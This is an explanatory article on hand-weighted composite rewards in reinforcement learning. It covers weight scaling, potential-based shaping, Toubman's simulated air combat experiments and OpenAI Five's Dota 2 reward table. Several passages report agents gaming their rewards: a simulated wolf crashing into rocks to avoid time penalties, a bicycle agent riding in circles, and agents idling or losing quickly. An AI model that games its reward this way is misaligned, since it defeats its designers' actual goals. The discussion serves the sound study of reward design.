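# Hand-weighted reward functions that combine winning, speed and resource use

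## What a composite reward is and what its weights do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A complete run, such as one game or one drive, is called an episode. Over many episodes, training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In many projects, an engineer or a subject expert decides what earns reward and how much, and writes the formula by hand.

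Very often the formula is a weighted sum. The designer lists the things that matter, finds a way to measure each of them, multiplies each measurement by a number that reflects its importance, and adds up the results. The sum is a composite reward, and the multipliers are its weights. A typical one combines success, speed and economy:

R = w₁ · outcome + w₂ · speed + w₃ · thrift

The outcome term scores success, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The speed term is higher the sooner the episode ends, and the thrift term is higher the less fuel, ammunition or money the agent uses. Researchers have written rewards of roughly this shape for simulated air combat, where the resource is missiles, and weighted sums are just as common in civilian engineering. For example, a wind turbine that runs for maximum power wears out sooner. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) report in *A Practical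 Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that wind farm controllers often trade power against wear through a weighted sum, with weights that come from the operators' expertise. Such weights usually stay fixed once training begins.

### Policies, returns and what the designer wants

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode. Training optimizes only the average return, so two policies with the same average count as equally good, even if a person watching would strongly prefer one.

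Most training methods also shrink rewards that lie further in the future. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The return then becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ below 1, this sum stays finite even if the task never ends, and *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this as the reason for discounting. With γ equal to 1, the return is the plain total. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider the plain total the right measure for tasks that end, but they note that nearly all the self-driving research they reviewed discounts anyway because it helps the learning algorithms.

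Discounting also favors faster wins, even when the reward formula has no time term. At γ = 0.99, a win 20 steps away counts for 0.82 of its value and a win 200 steps away for 0.13. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward with discounting to capture both aims implicitly, and got acceptable results. The later study tried several explicit ways of combining the aims and found some better policies.

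The true objective is what the designer wants from the agent, whether or not anybody has written it down. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective and may differ from it. Misweighting is measuring all the right things but giving them the wrong relative importance. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but defeats its purpose. Over-optimisation occurs when further gains on the proxy lower performance on the true objective.

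Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, has proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses this idea, called the reward hypothesis, and points out that problems with several objectives still exist even if it is true. Somebody has to convert the scores on those objectives into one value, and a weighted sum is one way to do so. Hayes and colleagues add that some preferences do not fit a weighted sum. For example, no single weight on fuel can represent the preferences of someone who does not care about it until the reserve runs low, and then cares a great deal.

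### Why experts add terms to a win-or-loss signal

The simplest reward for a contest is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. This reward is sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives it, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random and random play hardly ever wins. *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes this difficulty in simulated dogfights. An aircraft has its opponent in the firing envelope only when it is neither too near nor too far and two separate angles between the planes are both under 60 degrees. Getting there takes a long sequence of correct manoeuvres, and until the agent happens to complete one, it has almost no information about which of its actions were good.

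An agent must reach a goal at least once before it can learn the best way there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that if the agent's starting estimates are too pessimistic, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate behaviour such as closing the distance to the opponent or keeping it in view. The added terms give the agent something to learn from on every step instead of once in ten thousand episodes.

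A reward function may also include speed and resource use because people sometimes want a task done quickly and with few resources, whether or not this helps the agent learn. Knox and colleagues, for example, list time spent driving, fuel consumption and vehicle wear among the things that determine how good a drive was, alongside progress to the destination, collisions and obedience to the law.

A speed term can measure an outcome the designer wants or hint at how the agent should behave, and it is written the same way in both cases. A measure of a wanted outcome belongs in the reward permanently, with the right weight. A hint is there to help the agent learn, but the agent may end up pursuing it for its own sake. Zhu and colleagues warn of this problem in air combat, where rewards based on expert experience can easily pull learning away from the original task.

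### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a designer scales all three terms to run from 0 to 1 and sets the weights at 0.8 for outcome, 0.1 for speed and 0.1 for thrift. Going from the slowest possible episode to the fastest adds 0.1 to the return. Raising the probability of a win by 12.5 percentage points adds the same amount to the average return (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1). If thrift stayed equal, an agent that wins 70% of its games at the slowest pace would therefore earn the same average return by playing at top speed and winning 57.5%. If it could win 58% at top speed, training would favour the fast style. The designer may never have considered that trade when choosing the weights.

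Only the ratios between the weights affect how policies rank. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every return ten times larger but leaves the ranking unchanged. The convention of using weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, as *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* does, is therefore harmless. However, a weight of 0.1 represents a tenth of the total importance only if all the terms vary over the same range.

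In practice they seldom do. Suppose the designer defines speed as 1 minus the duration divided by a 60-minute limit, and every policy the agent could plausibly learn finishes in 10 to 12 minutes. The speed score then varies only between 0.80 and 0.83. At a weight of 0.1, the difference between the fastest and slowest plausible play is worth about 0.4 percentage points of win probability, so the agent will largely ignore time. If the designer rescales the term so that 12 minutes scores 0 and 10 minutes scores 1, the difference is worth 12.5 points again, thirty times as much, even though the weight is still 0.1. Measuring fuel in kilograms instead of tonnes likewise multiplies its effective weight by a thousand. The effective weight also depends on how often the agent receives a reward. A bonus of 0.01 per step looks trivial beside a win worth 1, but it adds up to 5 over an episode of 500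 steps.

An exchange rate also does not determine how much of each thing the agent delivers. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to double a power system's average output. Doubling the weight on output will not reliably do this, because the link between weights and results can be non-linear. As an invented example, suppose a task allows only three policies and the outcome weight stays at 0.8 while the speed weight rises. The last four columns give the average return at each speed weight.

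| Policy | Win probability | Speed score | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.2 | **0.66** | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Brisk | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.65 | **0.70** | **0.80** | 0.90 |
| Rushed | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.76 | **0.94** |

Doubling the speed weight from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the agent from careful to brisk play and more than doubles its speed score. Doubling it again, to 0.4, changes nothing. Somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent abruptly starts to win a third fewer games. Real tasks allow many more than three policies, so the jumps are often smaller, but the designer still cannot predict the result from the weights alone.

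According to Hayes and colleagues, designers guess a set of weights, train an agent, look at its behaviour, and adjust the weights until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this a "semi-blind manual process". It samples only a few of the possible weightings, so the policy the designer accepts may be far from the best one available. They also object that it leaves an engineer to guess at trade-offs that someone else should make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir.

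The effects of extreme weights are easier to predict. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) tested six sets of weights on a task with separate penalties for each time step, accelerating backward and accelerating forward. Three of the sets gave time a weight of zero. With those weights, the agent could learn to choose the null action every time, which avoided both acceleration penalties. It did not complete the task, but no term with a positive weight penalized that failure.

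### How a time penalty can teach an agent to lose

Losing quickly, like doing nothing, can earn an agent more reward than trying to win, even when every weight looks sensible. If the agent in the earlier example, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, collects the speed and thrift terms whether it wins or not, an immediate defeat with all resources intact earns 0.2. A slow attempt that uses up its resources and wins with probability p earns 0.8p on average, so losing immediately earns more when p is below 25%.

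The problem is starker when the reward function directly subtracts for time. Suppose a win gives +10, a loss gives −1, each step subtracts 0.1, and the game stops after 20 steps with no further penalty. An agent that plays to the limit and wins with probability p has an average return of 10p − 2, while an agent that loses immediately gets about −1. The two returns are equal at about p = 0.1. An agent that wins half its games should play on, since its average return is +3. But every agent starts out unskilled, and one that wins only 5% of its games averages −1.5 by playing on, so training will push it towards losing immediately. An agent that loses on the first step gets no practice at winning, so its win rate may never rise to 50%.

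*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a ChinAI newsletter issue with a translated article, describes a game with almost the same weights. Researchers trained simulated wolves to catch sheep, with +10 for a catch, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at hunting. They had learned to run into a rock, because a failed chase of more than ten seconds lost more points than a collision. The story went viral on the Chinese web, where many viewers thought the wolf's situation resembled their own working lives.

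One of the game's designers, known as Sdust, blamed the failure mainly on too little training, and with more rounds the wolf did learn to catch sheep. This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. Hunting was the best policy under that reward, and the weights discouraged it only while the wolf was unskilled. In a longer run, chance successes can get an agent past the break-even point. To avoid relying on chance, a designer can keep the total time penalty below the penalty for a loss. In the 20-step game, a penalty of 0.04 per step adds up to at most 0.8, so giving up at once is never the better choice.

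Raising the penalty for losing would also remove the incentive to lose, but it can give the agent an incentive to do nothing in tasks that allow it. Knox and colleagues observe that a heavy penalty for collisions can leave a self-driving agent stuck not moving, because it has correctly learned that it drives too badly for moving to be worth the risk. Whether a given weight has this effect depends on how well the agent currently drives, which changes during training.

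### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how a designer can add reward to speed up learning, with a guarantee that the addition does not change what the agent finally learns.

The kind of failure they wanted to rule out is easy to construct. In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) uses a bicycle on a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. To help the agent, the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. A move right now gives +2 and a move left still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth, and it can collect more reward by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into the same problem in an actual experiment. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards the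 goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy is to take back, when the agent leaves a good position, whatever it received for getting there. The designer gives each state s (each situation the agent can be in) a number Φ(s), its potential, which is typically higher nearer the goal. For every move from a state s to a next state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

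F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is best with F added if and only if it is best without it. In the bicycle example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and no discounting, F adds 3 for a move right and subtracts 3 for a move left, so a round trip still has a total reward of −2, as it did without F.

The reason is mostly bookkeeping. Add up F over an episode of N steps, with the usual discounting. The potential of every state along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what remains:

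shaped return = original return + γᴺ · Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. If the potential at the end is zero, shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. As Klassen remarks, this means a policy that is nearly the best under the shaped reward is nearly the best under the original. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal.

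The agent can still learn much faster with shaping. Wiewiora showed that for a common family of algorithms, which keep a running estimate of the future reward each action will bring, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's starting estimates. The designer is giving the agent a first guess, which can be crude because the agent corrects it with experience. In one experiment in Klassen's slides, an agent crosses a grid on which each attempted move works 80% of the time. The potential is the negative of a rough estimate of the number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

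The potential has to be zero in whatever state an episode ends, including one that ends only because time has run out. This condition is easy to overlook, and Grześ gives an example of what happens without it. An agent can finish in either of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first yields 100 + 10γ and the second 1000γ, so for any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent learns to finish in the state that gives no reward.

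Rewarding an agent for the resources it has left at the end breaks this condition. Suppose that a win is worth 1, the agent starts with four missiles, and each unused missile adds 0.05. A policy that fires all four and wins 80% of the time returns 0.80. A policy that fires one and wins 70% returns 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the bonus reverses their order. The missile term becomes a proper potential-based term if Φ is 0.05 for each missile still on board and zero once the episode is over, with no discounting. Each shot then subtracts 0.05, and the last step subtracts 0.05 for every missile that remains. Both policies lose 0.20 in total, so they return 0.60 and 0.50, in the original order. In this form the term does not make the best policy use fewer missiles. A bonus that does change how many missiles the best policy fires also changes the task, and whether that change is an improvement depends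 on whether a missile is really worth five percentage points of win probability.

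## Air combat simulations: rewarding wins, speed and saved missiles

Fighter pilots train partly in simulators, against computer-controlled aircraft. Writing the behaviour of these aircraft by hand takes experts a lot of time, so researchers at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR have tried to let the aircraft learn their own tactics. In their early work, they used a reward that combined winning, finishing quickly and saving missiles, with weights they chose from their knowledge of air combat.

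In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) compared this reward with a plain win-or-loss signal and with a new reward for the quality of each shot. Toubman reported a revised version of the experiment in his doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Calculated Moves* (2020). In both experiments, a pair of aircraft learned the same fights with and without the extra terms. In this fairly direct test of their effect, the extra terms did not help the pair win.

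### Two aircraft against one

The learning pair, a lead and a wingman, faces one opponent that patrols a stretch of airspace and follows a fixed script. Every aircraft carries four missiles, so the pair starts with eight. In the simulator, which Toubman describes in an appendix to the thesis, the aircraft move in a flat plane, without gravity or air resistance. Before it can fire, an aircraft has to find the enemy and track it with a forward-facing radar with a range of 100 km. An encounter ends when a missile hits any of the three aircraft, or after ten minutes of simulated time. If time runs out, the learning pair loses.

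The chance that a missile destroys the target it reaches, which Toubman calls the probability-of-kill, falls with the distance the missile has flown. In the thesis, it is 100% up to 50 km, 90% at 63 km, 10% at 71 km and zero at 80 km. In the 2015 experiment, it fell linearly from 100% at launch to zero at 80 km, so a missile that reached its target after flying 40 km had a 50% chance of destroying it.

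The pair learned in four scenarios. In the basic scenario, the opponent attacks but does not try to evade missiles. In the close-range scenario, it waits to fire until it is closer, which makes its missiles more dangerous. In the evasive scenario, it dodges missiles. In the mixed scenario, it keeps to one of these three behaviours until it loses, then picks one at random.

### Dynamic scripting

The aircraft learn by dynamic scripting, a form of reinforcement learning first developed for video games. Each aircraft has a rulebase, a list of if-then rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might make the aircraft fire at an enemy within 80 km, and another might make it turn around when it detects an incoming missile. Some rules come in several versions, with different turning angles or firing distances.

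Before each encounter, the algorithm picks a limited number of rules from the rulebase and combines them into a script, which is the aircraft's policy for that encounter. Each rule has a selection score, and the algorithm picks higher-scoring rules more often. Toubman calls these scores weights, but they are separate from the weights in the reward. In the thesis experiment, the lead and the wingman each have their own rulebase and exchange information during the fight, as Toubman explains in an earlier chapter.

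After the encounter, the aircraft receive a reward between 0 and 1, and the algorithm changes the scores of the rules that contributed:

change in score = max(100 × (reward − 0.5), −25)

A reward of 1 adds 50 points to a rule's score, and a reward of 0.5 changes nothing. A reward of 0 would subtract 50 points, but the formula caps deductions at 25. Toubman added this cap after early trials because a rule that usually leads to wins will sometimes be used in a loss, and a large deduction could push its score so low that the algorithm would no longer select it. Toubman told the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator that the points go to the building blocks of the behaviour and not to the model as a whole.

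Because people wrote the rules, the aircraft are somewhat competent from the start. In the 2015 experiment, the pair won around 30% of its early encounters with the evasive opponent. Sparse reward was therefore a much milder problem than in simulations where the agent must first learn to fly.

### Three ways to score an encounter

The binary reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Toubman criticizes it as sparse, because after a loss the pair cannot tell whether it came close to winning. He also calls it unstable, because chance affects whether a shot hits, so a good shot can earn nothing and a poor one can earn the full reward.

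The composite reward, which Toubman calls the domain-reward, was his answer to the first problem. It gives three quarters of the weight to the outcome, one eighth to time and one eighth to missiles. With eight missiles and a limit of ten minutes, the thesis's formulas are:

reward for a loss = 1/8 · (missiles fired / 8) + 1/8 · (minutes / 10)

reward for a win = 3/4 + 1/8 · max(0, 1 − missiles fired / 7) + 1/8 · (1 − minutes / 10)

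For example, a win in two minutes with two missiles earns 0.75 for the outcome, 0.089 for missiles and 0.1 for time, or about 0.94 in total.

| Encounter | Outcome part | Missile part | Time part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in 2 minutes with 2 missiles | 0.75 | 0.089 | 0.100 | 0.94 |
| Worst win: 10 minutes, 7 or 8 missiles | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Best loss: 10 minutes, 8 missiles | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
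| Worst loss: immediate, no missiles fired | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A winning pair earns more for finishing early and firing few missiles, but both terms reverse after a loss, so a losing pair earns more for surviving longer and firing more. Toubman reasons that a pair that survives for a long time probably defends itself well. He also reasons that a pair that has fired all its missiles has created many chances to win, and that over many encounters one of those chances will succeed. He also wanted to credit good shots that failed through bad luck.

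The reversal also keeps an agent from learning to lose quickly. A pair shot down immediately with all eight missiles unused earns nothing, whereas without the reversal it would earn 0.25, the most any loss could earn. Every win also scores at least 0.5 more than every loss.

Toubman's formula for the missile score divides by seven instead of eight to allow for the one missile that any win requires. But it divides the number of missiles fired, so a pair that wins with a single missile receives only six sevenths of the missile score and a total reward of at most about 0.98. The score reaches zero at the seventh missile, so firing the eighth does not lower it further. Toubman does not mention either effect in the thesis. In the 2015 paper, Toubman and colleagues describe the term as the number of missiles left divided by seven, which gives a one-missile win the full missile score, as intended.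 The two versions never differ by more than 0.018, so the choice between them probably had little influence on the results.

The third reward, which Toubman calls the aa-reward (for air-to-air), was meant to remove luck. When the first missile reaches its target, the team that fired it receives that missile's probability-of-kill as a reward, whether or not the missile would have destroyed the target. Each later missile earns its own probability-of-kill multiplied by what remains of a total of 1. In Toubman's example, the first missile has a probability-of-kill of 0.1 and earns 0.1, which leaves 0.9. The second has a probability-of-kill of 0.8 and earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves 0.18 for any others.

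The amount left after each missile is the probability that no missile so far would have destroyed its target. If hits are independent of each other, the amount each missile earns is the probability that it would have scored the first kill. A team's total is the probability that it would have won the encounter given the shots both sides took, which is also the average value of the binary reward for those shots. The third reward thus still has winning as its only aim, with no penalty for using time or missiles. It has no weights to choose, which Toubman regards as one of its advantages.

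### Win rates under the three rewards

For the thesis, Toubman tested each of the three rewards in each of the four scenarios, simulating 150 training runs for each of the twelve combinations, or 1,800 runs in all. A run lasted 100 encounters in the basic and close-range scenarios and 150 in the other two, where the pair was still improving after 100. The table shows the average share of encounters that the pair won at the end of training.

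| Scenario | Binary | Composite | Probability-of-kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Close range | 0.645 | 0.610 | 0.723 |
| Evasive | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.683 |
| Mixed | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Average | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.715 |

The composite reward produced slightly fewer wins on average than the binary reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 600 runs for each reward, a rough calculation from Toubman's reported standard deviations puts the effect of adding the time and missile terms between about −2.7 and +0.7 percentage points (95% range), so a useful benefit is unlikely. The probability-of-kill reward did significantly better than both of the others, beating the binary reward by 8 percentage points, a relative increase of 12.6%.

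Toubman also measured how fast the pair learned, using a turning point counted in encounters, where a lower number means faster learning. The turning point averaged 27.8 encounters for the binary reward, 30.4 for the composite reward and 26.9 for the probability-of-kill reward. Toubman describes the composite reward as worse than both alternatives on this measure, but the only pairwise difference he reports as significant is between the composite and probability-of-kill rewards. So there is no sign that the extra terms made learning faster, and only weak evidence that they made it slower than the binary win-or-loss reward did.

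The 2015 experiment had a similar result. It also used 150 runs for each combination of reward and opponent tactic, with 100 encounters per run, or 300 against the evasive and mixed tactics. Toubman and colleagues reported how far the probability-of-kill reward led each alternative once performance had stabilized.

| Opponent's tactic | Lead over composite | Lead over binary |
|---|---|---|
| Default (basic) | 10.0% | 10.9% |
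| Evading | 18.1% | 15.0% |
| Close range | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| Mixed | 15.1% | 11.0% |

The composite reward did worse than the binary reward for three of the four tactics, because in those cases the lead over the composite reward is larger than the lead over the binary one. Toubman and colleagues concluded that domain knowledge "in its current form" lowered performance compared with rewarding only wins. However, their significance tests covered all three rewards together and did not compare these two directly. The experiments are also not independent, because the thesis chapter builds on the paper and uses the same learning method and much the same fights. Together, the experiments are good evidence that these terms with these weights did not help, and weaker evidence that they made performance worse.

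Both experiments measured success only by wins. Toubman does not report how long the encounters lasted or how many missiles the pair fired under each reward. The composite reward may have produced faster wins with fewer missiles, in which case it did part of what its designers wanted while lowering the win rate by about one percentage point. The result is a failure if time and missiles were in the reward only to help the pair win, but if they mattered for their own sake, the win rate alone is not enough to judge whether the composite reward failed.

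The win rate is a stand-in for the true objective. Toubman writes that the best behaviour for a simulated opponent may be whatever gives the human trainees the most training value. An opponent that wins 72% of its fights is not necessarily a better training partner than one that wins 63%. In 2015, he and his colleagues said they rewarded optimal behaviour instead of realistic behaviour because it was easier to quantify. In his thesis abstract, Toubman leaves the validity of the learned behaviour to future research.

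### Why the extra terms did not help

Toubman reasons that three quarters of the composite reward works in the same way as the binary reward, so the worse performance appears to come from the two terms he added. In 2015, he and his colleagues had written that time and missile use may be valid indicators of performance but that their importance is hard to balance in a single reward. Neither explanation covers how the added terms would worsen performance, but the published formulas suggest two mechanisms that Toubman does not discuss.

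The composite reward for a loss ranges from 0 to 0.25 so that the pair can distinguish a narrow defeat from a hopeless one. But the formula that updates the rules subtracts 25 points, its maximum, for any reward of 0.25 or less. A pair that survives for ten minutes and fires all its missiles therefore loses as many points as a pair that dies at once without firing. Every losing pair also loses 25 points under the binary reward, so the composite reward adds no information about losses.

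The composite reward still distinguished between wins. Under the binary reward, every win adds 50 points. Under the composite reward, a win in two minutes with two missiles adds 44, and the slowest win with the most missiles used adds 25. In practice, the two extra terms only reduced the value of a win, by up to half.

Toubman wanted a losing pair to fire more missiles so that it would eventually find a shot that worked. With the floor in place, firing more makes no difference to the update after a loss, but each extra missile takes about 1.8 points off the update after a win, so the reward only discourages firing. Smaller gains from winning would also tend to slow learning, which fits the later turning points, although the experiment did not test this.

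Each design decision was reasonable on its own. The floor protected good rules from bad luck, and the graded rewards for losses gave credit for effort. The problem arises only when they are combined, and checking the reward formula alone would not reveal it.

Changing the weights would not easily solve this either. For a good loss to count for more than a bad one, the best loss must score above 0.25, which requires an outcome weight below 0.75. But then the slowest wins that use the most missiles also score below 0.75 and add fewer than 25 points. At an outcome weight of 0.5, such a win would add nothing. The designer would do better to change the update formula or use different weights for wins and losses.

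The second mechanism is that a policy can make up for fewer wins by winning faster and with fewer missiles. A policy that wins 80% of its encounters but always takes the full ten minutes and fires all eight missiles, whether it wins or loses, has an average reward of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Another policy always fires one missile and finishes almost immediately, whether it wins or loses. It gets 0.98 for a win and 0.02 for a loss, so it averages slightly more than 0.65 if it wins only 66% of the time. This is an extreme case, since missiles take time to reach their targets. A policy that always finishes in two minutes and fires two missiles has to win 68% of its encounters to get a higher average reward than the slow one.

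The update formula favors speed even more, because it ignores the credit that the slow policy earns for its long losses. The slow policy gains 25 points in 80% of its encounters and loses 25 in the rest, for an average of +15. The two-minute policy gains 44 or loses 25, so it reaches the same average by winning about 58% of the time. Under the binary reward, the rules behind the slow policy would gain an average of 35 points per encounter, and those behind the fast one 18.5. A learner with the composite reward could therefore rate two sets of rules equally even though one wins 22 percentage points more often.

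We can't tell whether the scripts in the experiment differed this much without data on durations and missile use. If playing fast and saving missiles also tends to win fights, the speed and missile terms rarely conflict with the outcome, and their weights relative to winning do little harm. The small difference in win rates suggests that large conflicts were rare.

Toubman cautions that he designed the composite reward by hand, and that other weights or terms might give as much information and lead to better performance. He did not try any, and finding them would take trial and error. He also says that three rewards are too few to show what dense or stable rewards do in general.

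### What else changed with the third reward

The probability-of-kill reward's 8-point advantage may come partly from longer encounters, although it may well be true that designers should reward an action's expected result instead of its actual result. In the thesis, a missile that reached its target could end the encounter under the binary and composite rewards. Under the probability-of-kill reward, the missile left its target unharmed and the fight went on. The pair could then fire again and learn from several shots in an encounter where the other pairs might have learned from one. Toubman presents this as a benefit, since the aircraft gather more information.

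In the 2015 experiment, Toubman and colleagues made the missiles harmless so that the aircraft could learn from the probability-of-kill reward. A random draw still determined whether each missile would have hit, and the team with the first such hit won. The paper does not specify whether the missiles were also harmless under the other two rewards.

The rewards also differ in how they change the rules' scores. Suppose a script produces shots that give the pair a 40% chance of winning. Under the binary reward, its rules gain 50 points in 40% of encounters and lose 25 in the others, an average gain of 5 points. Under the probability-of-kill reward, the script receives 0.4 every time and its rules lose 10 points. The algorithm thus raises the scores of a mediocre script's rules under the binary reward and lowers them under the probability-of-kill reward, even though the average reward is 0.4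 in both cases. This calculation is not in the thesis either, but it offers another possible reason why the third reward led to better rules. Separating these causes would require an experiment that kept the encounters and the average updates the same.

The comparison between the binary and composite rewards avoids the first of these problems, because encounters ended in the same way under both. It is therefore the more reliable of the two findings, at least for dynamic scripting, but it may not carry over to other learning methods. A dynamic scripting agent can only recombine rules that people have written, which Toubman and colleagues give as one reason the win rate levelled off well below 100%. An agent that has to work out its own manoeuvres would have more to gain from intermediate rewards and more ways to exploit them.

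### Weights in other air combat studies

Yao and colleagues (2015), whose formula Toubman discusses, chose similar weights for slightly different terms. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate behaviours and keeps those that score best. They gave a weight of 0.7 to the outcome, with a win counting as 1, a draw as one third and a loss as 0. They gave 0.2 to the share of time that no enemy radar or missile was tracking the aircraft, and 0.1 to the share of its missiles that hit.

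Toubman objects to the safety term for teams of two, because one aircraft may have to put itself in danger so that the other can shoot. He also prefers to count shots fired instead of hits, because a good shot can fail by chance. The formula might reward caution too much even for a single aircraft. If an aircraft avoids the fight, stays safe throughout and gets a draw, it scores 0.23 + 0.2 = 0.43. An aircraft that fights, is safe for half the time and hits with half its missiles needs to win about 40% of its encounters to score as much, assuming it loses the rest. A weak agent could therefore score higher by avoiding the fight, as in the driving example with the heavy collision penalty.

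Some air combat reward functions combine rewards at each step with a reward at the end. Toubman describes a simulated gun fight by Leuenberger and Wiering (2018), in which the agent received 5 points for each bullet that hit, lost 25 if the opponent destroyed it, and received up to 0.1 at each step for flying high, to keep it from crashing. Five hits destroyed an aircraft, so a kill earned 25 points, the same as 250 steps at maximum altitude.

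Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, trained teams of two aircraft against each other. Their reward was a weighted sum of the result (0.3), positional advantage (0.4) and avoiding missiles (0.3). They chose these weights empirically and kept them fixed in all experiments. The reward had no term for time or for missiles used.

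The weights of 0.3 for the result, 0.4 for positional advantage and 0.3 for threat don't show which term would dominate, because the terms have different ranges and future rewards are discounted. The result term is +1,000 for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat, while at each step the advantage term lies between 0 and 1 and the threat term between −1 and 0. After weighting, a victory is worth 300 points and a step in a perfect position at most 0.4, so it would take 750 such steps to equal one victory. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a victory 300 steps away is worth about 15 points now, and 300 steps in a near-perfect position are worth up to 38.

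The advantage term rewards the aircraft at every step for pointing its nose at the enemy and being close to it. Toubman had warned that a similar formula by another group might keep an agent from manoeuvring defensively first to set up a better shot later. Li and colleagues show an example in which their aircraft first evade missiles and then turn to attack, so their reward did not rule out such tactics. Their simulated team won about 90% of its training encounters after 1,000 episodes. All the methods they compared used the same reward weights, so the results are evidence for the learning algorithm but not much evidence about the weights.

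*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, released in August 2026, that includes a ready-made reward of this kind. The reward is a sum of separately weighted terms, including winning and losing, survival, the geometry of the pursuit and a penalty for launching missiles. Users set the weights in a configuration file, where a weight of zero switches a term off, and can plot what each term contributes. This makes it easy to repeat Toubman's comparison between a reward with extra terms and one without them, although Sun and Tan do not report such a test.

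In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated F-16 with five missiles and five defensive countermeasures in fights of up to three minutes. Their training reward penalizes each missile or countermeasure used, and rewards destroying the opponent and staying behind it. They do not give the weights, and they describe no reward for finishing a fight quickly.

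Jung and colleagues report the success rate, the time to eliminate the opponent and the number of missiles per elimination separately. Against the hardest opponent, their method won 76.8% of its fights and the best existing method won 65.4%. They note that an agent might raise its success rate by firing more missiles, but they could rule this out because their method used about as many missiles per elimination as the other methods, or fewer. The missile count should be treated with some caution, since they say in one place that it covers only successful fights and in another that it records five missiles for every defeat.

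## Strategy and racing games: points for progress alongside the win

The strongest case for hand-set weights comes from OpenAI Five, which learned to play the team game Dota 2. Unlike Toubman's aircraft, it began with random play. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it beat the reigning world champions two games to none. It also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games that its opponents abandoned.

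### OpenAI Five's reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, who collects gold and experience by killing enemies, including creeps, the weak computer-controlled units that keep coming throughout the game. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 time steps for OpenAI Five. The agent learned by playing against itself, with a fifth of its games against older versions.

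The true objective was to beat professional players at Dota 2. The proxy reward added points for things that experienced players generally consider good. The developers wrote this reward once, at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game. They adjusted it slightly when new versions of the game came out, and found that their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well".

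| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Every hero |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Every hero |
| Unlocking mega creeps, a stronger kind of creep | 4 | Every hero |
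| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Every hero |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
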